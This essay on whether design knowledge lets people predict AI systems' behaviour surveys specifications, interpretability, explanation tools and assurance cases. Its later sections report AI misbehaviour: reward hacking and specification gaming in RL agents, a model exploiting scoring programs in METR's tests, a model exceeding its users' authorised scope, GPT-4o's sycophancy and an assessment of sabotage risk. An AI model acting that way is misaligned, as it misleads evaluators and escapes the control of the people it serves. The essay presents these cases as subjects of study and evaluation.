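A high-risk rating means the same in both groups, because 60% of the people who receive one are arrested again. The tool also identifies 60% of future arrests in each group. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in the other group to be rated high-risk. Anyone who knew the requirement and the arrest rates could have calculated this without seeing the model, but the disparity became widely known only after journalists measured it.

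### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll also claims that inscrutability is always a choice. Aircraft are extremely complex, but their makers give strong guarantees of safety, so complexity alone doesn't excuse inscrutability. An advertising company that can't say why it showed someone a particular advertisement could have built a system that records the reasons. And since computers are deterministic, engineers can make any program reproducible.

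The last point has held up fairly well for language models. Thinking Machines Lab made a model's replies repeatable, though the model ran somewhat slower. Operators can therefore choose between reproducibility and speed, and many choose speed.

That option doesn't exist for other kinds of opacity. Nobody knows how to build a chat assistant with today's abilities whose workings specialists can follow. A company can choose a simpler product or none at all, but it can't pay extra for a transparent version of such an assistant. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) states the claim more carefully. It grants that some learned systems are hard to predict and interpret, and says only that fielding such a system instead of an interpretable one is a design decision.

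### What disclosing code can and can't prove

The same article states that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. In the 2018 paper, Kroll makes a different and unqualified claim, that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding of a system.

There is strong evidence that reading a system's code is not enough to understand it. The code of a learned system doesn't contain the rule it learned, and readers miss a great deal even in conventional software. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that threatened the security of most internet users, stayed in openly published code for two years before anyone noticed. A person who reads a published rule also can't tell whether officials used it in her case.

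To show that disclosure isn't necessary, Kroll and colleagues turn to cryptography. Suppose a tax office wants to keep its rule for choosing audits secret, so that tax cheats can't exploit it, but also wants to prove that it treats everyone by the same rule. It could do this in three steps:

1. Before any tax returns arrive, the office publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the office can't later find a different rule that fits it.
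2. It applies the rule to each return.
3. With each decision it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that the committed rule gives this result, without revealing the rule.

The United States gives out some visas by lottery, and a dishonest official could rerun the program until a favoured applicant won. Reading the code would not reveal this, because an honest draw could have produced any of those results. One standard remedy is to have the agency and an outside observer each commit to a secret number from 1 to 100. If the agency chooses 37 and the observer 85, they add the numbers to get 122, subtract 100, and start the draw from 22. Neither can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's number.

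These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the same rule, fixed in advance, applies to everyone. They don't establish that the rule is good. A bank could commit to the weights of a neural network and prove that it used them for every applicant, even if nobody at the bank understood the network. So cryptography supports the careful 2017 claim that people can demonstrate some kinds of fairness without disclosing code, but it gives little support to the 2018 claim about understanding.

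Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias either, because bias often comes from society rather than the code. A lender may apply one rule with perfect consistency to records that reflect decades of unequal treatment, so someone also has to measure the results. The 2018 paper includes such measurements alongside knowledge of the design.

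### Predicting a thing from what it is for

People often predict what a thing will do from what it was made to do. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a clockwork clock. Someone could use physics to work out from the clock's parts that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes. She could also predict this from knowing that the clock was made to tell the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first method the physical stance and the second the design stance. He added an intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals. To predict a chess computer's move, an opponent can ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

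The design stance saves a lot of work, but as Dennett himself said, it is reliable only while the thing works as designed. He held that predicting a malfunction requires the physical stance. If a gear in the clock has worn down, the hands may show eight minutes to five, which no one could predict from the clock's purpose.

The exception rarely matters for a clock, because clockmakers design every gear and have centuries of experience with how gears fail. Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network and hope that it produces a suitable function, but nobody designs the function that the network computes. A prediction from the design stance therefore assumes that training succeeded, when people are often trying to find out whether it did.

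The design stance also fails when a system's purpose is vague. We can predict that a spam filter will delete an offer of miracle pills, but we can't predict from its purpose what it will do with a shop's newsletter that some customers read and others never asked for.

### From a goal to something measurable

The philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò have turned Kroll's idea into a more definite demand, which they call design publicity. The people responsible for a system should publish what others need in order to judge whether its decisions are justified:

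- the goal, and why it is worth pursuing
- the translation of the goal into something a computer can measure
- evidence of performance, including the test data and the results
- proof that the same system decides every case, with an announcement whenever retraining changes it

How a goal is translated into something measurable matters most for prediction. Suppose an airline wants to identify customers who have stopped flying with it. It might count a customer as lost if she brought in no money for a year, or only if she also took no flights. A customer who flew twice that year on free miles is lost by the first definition but not by the second. The two definitions produce different training labels and therefore different models, even though the airline would describe its goal the same way in both cases.

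Loi and colleagues also imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor treats stopping an innocent fan as being as bad as letting a terrorist in, and so trains the system for overall accuracy. If one of 50,000 visitors is a terrorist, a system that stops nobody makes one mistake, while a system that catches him but also stops 20 innocent fans makes 20. By the vendor's measure, the useless system is better. If the vendor counted a missed terrorist as heavily as 1,000 wrongly stopped fans, the totals would be 1,000 and 20, and the system that catches him would be better. A critic could discover the problem from the translation, with no access to the network.

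Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, makes the related proposal that government officials should justify the goal, the chosen measure and the effects on different groups, instead of explaining individual decisions. One of her examples is Britain in 2020, when the government used a formula to predict A-level grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Officials explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the averages close to earlier years. This explanation let the public connect the harm to a decision, and after protests the head of the exam regulator resigned.

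The formula was not a machine-learning system, as Pamuk notes, so an expert could also have traced how it produced each grade. She concedes that with a learned model, the relationship between inputs and outputs may still be unintuitive even when the whole system can be justified.

### A feed meant to show valuable posts

An invented feed shows how far knowledge of the design can take a reader. The company wants to show people posts they will find valuable. Since it can't measure value directly, its engineers use predicted engagement. They decide that a reply is a better sign of value than a like, because it takes more effort, and settle on this score:

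score = probability of a like + 10 × probability of a reply

(X's published ranking weights of August 2026 have the same ratio between these two reactions.) The model might give three posts these probabilities:

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clear explanation of a new tax rule | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| A question about everyone's favourite film | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
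| An insult aimed at a football club's fans | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Someone who knows the goal and the formula can predict a lot about the feed. If two posts are equally likely to be liked, the one more likely to get replies will rank higher. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. Useful posts that people read without reacting will drop in the ranking, and authors who learn about the formula will ask more questions and start more arguments. Someone with this knowledge can also tell that the feed will sometimes work against its stated goal, and explain why.

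But she can't predict the probabilities in the table, which depend on the weights. The model may have learned that posts in a certain dialect get many replies, or its predictions may be badly wrong for a topic that was rare in the training data. She also can't predict how far insults will crowd out explanations, because that depends on what people write and how others react once the feed is running. A feed can have a political tilt even if nothing in its design refers to politics, as the experiments on X showed.

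The record of rejected alternatives might show that the engineers considered asking a sample of users whether each post had been worth their time, but dropped the idea because it was expensive. The reader would then know that the company was aware of the gap between engagement and value. This wouldn't help the reader predict tomorrow's feed, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute about who is to blame for the feed.

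### Missing records and false purposes

Outsiders often can't obtain information about a system's design decisions. Kroll writes that this information is always available, but a page later he concedes that the people who need it for a review generally can't get it. The two statements are compatible only if "available" means that the information exists somewhere. He argues that secrecy comes from the power of those who control a system, not from the technology, so lawmakers can require disclosure. Until they do, outsiders can measure what the system does.

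That is a fair answer when the organisation using a system also built it, but often it didn't. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* explains that public agencies frequently buy their tools from outside firms, and that confidentiality agreements can keep the development records even from the agency. The official who declares a tool fit for its purpose may then have little to go on besides the vendor's assurances, so anyone examining that decision will find hardly any reasons for it. Strandburg proposes that agencies refuse to sign confidentiality agreements that cover basic facts about the training data, the method of validation and the results.

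A stated purpose can also be false. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed engine software to cheat in emissions tests. People who trusted the official purpose wrongly predicted clean exhaust. The real purpose explained the cars' behaviour, but only insiders knew it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Knowing the purpose couldn't replace testing in this case, because outsiders needed testing to discover the real purpose.

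Experts can also disagree about a system whose operators are completely honest. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. According to Pamuk, the county has been remarkably open. It shared data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Experts still disagree about whether the tool treats black families and poor families unfairly. Pamuk blames the disagreement on the county's lack of a public justification for its choices. But part of the disagreement is about the tool's effects, and stating the goals more clearly would not resolve that part.

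### Systems with no single purpose

A clock's purpose determines what it should show at every moment, whereas a purpose like "to be helpful" determines almost nothing about how a chat assistant should respond. This looks like a serious problem for an argument that starts from a system's purpose.

One reply is that a general-purpose model has a definite purpose once somebody puts it to a particular use. The model's general abilities hardly matter to a hospital that wants an assistant to draft discharge letters. The hospital can require that each letter list every medicine in the patient's record and no others, and it can test this on thousands of old records before any patient receives a letter.

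The reply is weaker for a developer that offers the same model to the public. People bring it requests that nobody anticipated, so the developer can't write requirements for all of them. Developers have instead begun to publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave and which principles it should follow. If such a document determined what the model does, it would help explain the model as a clock's purpose helps explain the clock.

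In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested how well specifications guide language models' behavior, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two reasonable values against each other. For example, a company's request for help charging different prices in rich and poor regions sets business success against fairness. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

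Some of this is expected because the companies have different principles. But the researchers also compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own specification. Requests on which the models disagreed strongly were 5 to 13 times as likely as other requests to produce frequent violations. Often the problem was in the specification itself. A principle such as assuming that users mean well can conflict with a rule against helping people do harm, and it isn't always clear from the text which takes priority. Three AI models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed with one another only moderately.

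*SpecEval*, by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, appeared the same year and was more direct. It checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

Zhang and colleagues chose difficult requests, so their results don't show how often a specification fails in ordinary use. A specification probably predicts the answers to most everyday questions well enough. But people usually turn to it when a request is difficult, and it predicts those answers much less reliably.

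### When a system learns something else

A system can have a clear purpose, an honest design record and excellent test results, and still have learned a different function from the one its builders intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end.

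When the researchers moved the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it to the end. It had kept its skill at avoiding obstacles, but used the skill to get to the wrong place. Two different aims had earned exactly the same rewards during training:

| Position of the coin | Reward for an agent that seeks the coin | Reward for an agent that runs to the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the end (all training levels) | Yes | Yes |
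| Elsewhere | Yes | Only if it happens to touch the coin |

No amount of further training on the original levels could have distinguished these two agents. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Putting the coin in random places in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

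Specification gaming is different because the measure itself is wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

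The difference matters for Kroll's argument. A careful reader of the boat game's design could have noticed that scoring points was separate from finishing the race, just as a reader of the feed's formula can foresee the insults. In CoinRun, getting the coin was both the goal and what was rewarded, so there was no such mismatch to find. The clue was where the coins were in the training levels, and only someone who thought to check that would have seen it.

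Strandburg discusses a medical case in which researchers trained a neural network to estimate which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It did very well in tests. They also trained a less accurate model that people could read. The readable model rated patients with asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so sending these patients home based on its predictions could have killed them. Hospitals had routinely sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned from those results.

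The doctors and data scientists knew how hospitals treat asthma, so they could have foreseen this, but they noticed it only after reading the simpler model. The neural network had presumably picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. Strandburg concludes that design records may be enough to hold people accountable, but that it is much easier to anticipate how a rule will handle unusual cases if one can read the rule. Her conclusion fits the evidence on underspecification too. A single design record would have described all 50 image classifiers discussed earlier, although they differed widely on pixelated photographs.

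More capable models still have this problem. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. The tests were meant to measure ability, but the model sometimes satisfied the scorer without doing the task. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 20 by exploiting the scoring program and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if the testers leave out the tasks on which it cheated.

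In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI intended it to stay within that scope would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. OpenAI found the fault by testing the model before the public had access.

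### Is it malpractice to deploy an untested system?

Kroll's response to cases like these is that builders should validate their models. A lender's model may rate well-dressed borrowers as more likely to repay. Clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily buy a better suit, so a lender that validates the model properly should reject it. Kroll considers it malpractice for builders to skip this step, apply a learning algorithm to whatever data they have and then call the result inscrutable.

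Kroll and colleagues recall a radiation machine that regulators approved for treating patients based on the manufacturer's claims. Everyone knew what the machine was for, but a subtle bug allowed it to give dangerous doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths. Nobody would accept the complexity of its software as an excuse, and it is hard to see why a neural network should be treated more leniently.

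A workable charge of malpractice needs a standard, though, since even good doctors lose patients. Kroll requires that more responsible behaviour could have prevented the bad outcome, but he admits that what counts as responsible enough is "almost entirely unexplored". OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o without a required test for sycophancy, a risk it had already discussed. That looks like a fairly clear failure, but it is harder to judge a developer that tests for every known risk and then encounters a new one.

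Even with a good standard, the charge is about responsibility and doesn't help us predict what the system will do. A doctor who gives patients an untested drug does wrong because nobody knows its effects. Calling this malpractice assigns blame but adds nothing to our knowledge of the drug. Similarly, people who accuse builders of carelessness assume that the builders don't understand their system well enough, so the accusation can't also show that the system was understandable all along. The claim that inscrutability is a choice has a similar weakness. A company may be fully responsible for choosing an opaque model, but holding it responsible doesn't make the model easier to understand.

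Kroll's case is stronger on validation, which does produce knowledge. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, because trials have shown their effects on large groups of patients. A bank that has tested its model on past applicants, checked the errors for different groups and confirmed the results after deployment knows a good deal about the model. It may know enough to justify using it, even if it can't predict what the model will do with the next unusual applicant.

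For a narrow system with a measurable goal and fairly stable inputs, that may be all the understanding anyone needs. But tests of a general-purpose assistant cover only a small part of what people will ask of it, and a general statement of its purpose isn't enough to predict how it will handle the rest. Developers who took Kroll's standard seriously would have to restrict such a system to uses they had validated, or withhold it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

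## Which ways of building and documenting systems help people understand them?

Developers who want people to understand a system can explain its outputs, let users correct it, choose a simpler model or publish documents about it. Asking people whether these measures helped gives poor evidence, because many believe they understand a model when they don't. Testing what people can do afterwards, such as predict the model's output or notice its mistakes, is more informative.

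### Charts of what mattered

Many explanation tools give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. SHAP, one of the most widely used, takes its formula from game theory. It measures how much adding an input changes the prediction, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant 50 points if it has no information about her, 60 if it has only her income, 50 if it has only her age and 80 if it has both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after age, so its share is the average, 20. Age adds 0 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so its share is 10. The starting 50 points and the two shares add up to 80.

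A second model that always adds 20 points for income and 10 for age would get the same explanation. But if the applicant's income were missing, the first model would give her 50 points and the second would give her 60. A correct explanation of one prediction therefore isn't enough to predict what the model will do in another case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) points out that people also need some statistical fluency to read such scores.

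Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. Each received a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some had SHAP charts, and the others had charts of an additive model, which people can read directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the model's predictions jump at 38.

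Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one noticed that the data listed the same employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

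The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Fewer than 6% of participants could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Those who used the additive model's charts answered more factual questions correctly than those who used SHAP.

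Results were more encouraging in a smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), where most of the ten practitioners managed to answer questions with an explanation tool. The paper recommends good tutorials, but a tutorial alone isn't enough, since Kaur and colleagues had provided one too.

### A visible formula for apartment prices

Showing people the whole model might work better than attaching an explanation to it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts about an apartment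 or eight. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so the conditions differed almost entirely in what participants saw.

People who saw the formula that used two facts were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given a black-box model that used eight facts, even though participants would on average have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

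One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone, so the prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula had the information needed to spot this, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see it. The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to match the rest of the country.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, a warning about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed it. The researchers think the formula had distracted people from the apartment, and the effect of the warning supports this.

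The researchers designed the odd apartment after reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A visible formula can help someone looking for weaknesses, even if it hinders someone making a series of estimates. The participants were laypeople with little at stake, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can now turn importance scores into written explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* calls these explanations "trust heuristics rather than decision aids" in its subtitle, meaning that people take a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. The paper cites 2026 research in which fluent wording sustained people's trust in wrong answers. Another 2026 study, by Spillner and colleagues, found that the trust people reported didn't match how much they relied on the system.

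According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. Earlier experiments had found that explanations supporting an AI's answer make people rely on it too much. The paper proposes showing explanations when a user's trust is low, because a doubtful user may read them more critically.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which explanations of causes helped people notice when an AI was wrong, and others in which highlighting the relevant part of a question helped people judge the answer. It also notes that people working with an AI often do better than people alone but no better than the AI alone.

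A 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests why the results vary. People solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced their over-reliance on the AI when the explanations made its route much easier to check than the maze was to solve. Most readers can trace a route through a maze, but checking a written explanation of why a scan shows cancer requires knowing how to read scans.

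### Learning a classifier by correcting it

In explanatory debugging, a system shows users why it made a prediction, and they correct those reasons. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email program of this kind that sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It compares how often certain words occur in each folder:

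chance of a word in a folder = (its count + p) ÷ (count of all the words + sum of their p's)

Here p is a small number, normally 1, added to each word's count so that no chance is zero. Suppose the program uses ten words, and together they occur 40 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs four times in the hockey folder and never in the other. Its chances are 5/50 and 1/50, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by five. The program multiplies the factors for all the words and then adjusts the odds for the sizes of the folders.

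The screen shows the words that influenced the result, with the more influential ones larger, and a bar for the size of each folder. Users can add words, remove them or drag a word's bar higher, which raises its p. If a user raises the p of "Stanley" in the hockey folder from 1 to 6, the word's chance in that folder becomes 10/55 and the factor rises from five to about nine.

The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to improve the program, which had learned from only ten messages. Forty of them had the explanations and word controls, and the other 37 could only label messages. Afterwards everyone took a test on how such a program would sort 12 short messages and why. The group with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 and the other group 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic, where the group with explanations scored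 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. Neither group understood the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

The test somewhat favoured the first group, because its members had a chart of the important words in front of them. Their scores partly reflect their ability to use an explanation rather than their memory of how the program worked.

The group that saw explanations also trained better classifiers with less work. They labelled 47 messages each on average, compared with 182 in the other group, but their classifiers averaged 0.85 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the other group's averaged 0.77. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, however, the group without explanations scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. With enough labels, people who understood their classifier less well could still train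 a better one.

The method suits a classifier that starts with ten words and uses simple arithmetic. A person who clicks "not interested" on a post also trains the feed, but she can't see or correct what it learned from the click.

### Models that add up separate curves

An additive model gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

Here b is a starting value. Each function can have any shape, and people can read it as a curve or a table. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents software for building such models, calls them "glassbox" models, as opposed to black boxes that need an explanation afterwards. In this invented example, a bank predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, with b = 1:

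| Income | Points | Late payments | Points | Age | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20,000 | −0.8 | None | +0.6 | 18 to 25 | −0.3 |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | +0.2 | One or two | −0.4 | Over 25 | +0.1 |
| Over 40,000 | +0.9 | Three or more | −1.5 | | |

A 30-year-old who earns 30,000 and has made one late payment scores 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 points. The usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), turns this into a 71% chance of repayment. Without the late payment, she would score 1.9 points and have an 87% chance. A first late payment always lowers the score by one point, whatever the applicant's age or income, so a reader can work out every prediction from the table.

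Unusual curves can also reveal faults in the data. In Kaur and colleagues' additive model, the wrongly entered ages appear as a spike at 38 in the curve for age. The model was no less accurate than the black box explained by SHAP, classifying 90.7% of test cases correctly compared with 90.4%. If such a model made the mistake about asthma described in the previous section, doctors could correct it by changing a single term.

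Additive models, like the single perceptron, can't compute "exactly one of the two". The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no threshold can have the first two scores below it and the last two above it. Builders can add a function of two inputs, f12(x1, x2), and show it as a coloured grid. With 20 inputs there are 190 possible pairs. An image has far more, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel wouldn't tell anyone much anyway.

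### Should readable models replace black boxes?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. A simpler model that explains a black box must sometimes give a different output, because otherwise it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

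Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests, many models usually fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. One rule she gives as an example predicts a new arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from a Florida county, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

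Rudin's critics reply that fully readable models work only for data in tables. For photographs, speech or free text, no such model comes close to the accuracy of a neural network. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a user can see which stored bird's wing the program matched to the wing in the picture, although a neural network still computes how similar the two are.

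Readable rules can also be unfair, as many people would say of a rule that singles out young men, but people can at least see the rule and object to it. The apartment experiments support her case as it applies to an auditor who searches a formula for weaknesses, but not as it applies to the person at the desk.

For decisions based on a table of facts, Rudin's argument for readable models is the stronger one, and a lender that prefers a black box should have to show that the black box is clearly more accurate. Developers of chat assistants have no readable model to switch to.

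### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a feature over many units.

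The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the activity of everything else was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model alone made the model much worse at the task.

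The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies that information to the position where the closing mark belongs.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. In Python, a list inside a list needs two closing brackets. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 tokens average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

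Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models are both easier to interpret and more capable, but the researchers have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider the method infeasible for the most advanced models. They fully interpreted circuits for only three tasks, chosen because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day's work. In more complex tasks, a single unit can still represent several concepts.

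Sparse models may also help to explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse and ordinary models in pairs, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the unit for quotation marks in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. They tried this on only two tasks.

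A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. This is progress towards understanding a network from its weights, but only for small networks built for the purpose.

### Cards and specifications

Documents can help people who will never look inside a model. They differ in what a reader can learn from them and in who checks them:

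| Document | What a reader can predict or check | Who usually verifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Error rates on the tests and groups it lists | The developer, or outsiders if the model and test data are public |
| System card | Which risks the developer tested for, and the results | The developer and any outside testers it invites |
| Behaviour specification | How the model should respond, and whether odd behaviour is a fault or a policy | The developer, and researchers who compare answers with the text |
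| Assurance case | Whether the evidence supports a claim that the system is fit for a particular use | An independent assessor, where the law or a contract requires one |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019. A card states a model's intended uses and its results for different groups. The breakdown matters because a model that is wrong about 5% of people overall may be wrong about 3% of a group that makes up 90% of the population and 23% of everyone else. Many cards leave out this breakdown. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the section on training most often. They were much less likely to fill in the sections on evaluation and limitations, which would help readers most to predict a model's mistakes.

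System cards cover a whole product, including its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI has published them for major models since GPT-4 in 2023, and some include results from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Readers still depend on the developer's choice of tests. For example, OpenAI's required tests before the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy, so even a full report of them would have warned only readers who noticed the omission. Developers also need to say which version of a system a card describes, as auditors have asked X to do for its code.

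OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. If a company that runs a maths tutor tells the assistant not to give away answers, and a pupil tells it to ignore that rule, the company's instruction takes priority. A reader can therefore predict that the pupil should get a hint. The Model Spec also says the assistant should not flatter users, so when GPT-4o flattered them in April 2025, people could tell that this was a fault and not a policy.

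The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build biological weapons, but mostly explains the company's reasons and asks the model to use judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, but expects judgement to work better in situations nobody foresaw. A reader can predict with some confidence that Claude will refuse to help with a biological weapon, but not what advice it will give about a family quarrel. The constitution also doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models.

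Both companies use these documents in training, but the tests of specifications in the previous section showed that this doesn't guarantee a model will follow them.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a particular use. Engineers have long written these cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually calling them safety cases. They divide the main claim into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it.

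Take the hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters. The main claim might be that fewer than one letter in 50,000 reaches a patient with a wrong list of medicines. The hospital could support it with two pieces of evidence:

1. The assistant made no mistakes in 3,000 test letters, so its error rate is probably below 0.1%.
2. A separate program compares every letter with the patient's record and caught 99% of the errors that testers planted.

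If the assistant gets 0.1% of letters wrong and the program misses 1% of those errors, one letter in 100,000 will be wrong. An assessor who reads this argument can see that it assumes the two fail independently. If both misread the names of the same rare drugs, the program might miss most of the assistant's errors, and the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. The assessor could ask for a test with rare drugs. She would also want to repeat the hospital's tests, which is easier if the same input always produces the same letter.

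A model card with the same test results would not have shown this assumption. An assurance case is therefore the most useful of these documents for someone deciding whether to use a system, provided that the assessor is independent and competent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because the people who prepared it assumed that the plane was safe anyway. The review also criticised the company responsible for checking their work.

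AI developers have started to write similar arguments. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

### A refused phone contract

A person who has been refused a loan or a contract needs a much shorter explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK went to court to find out what that right covers.

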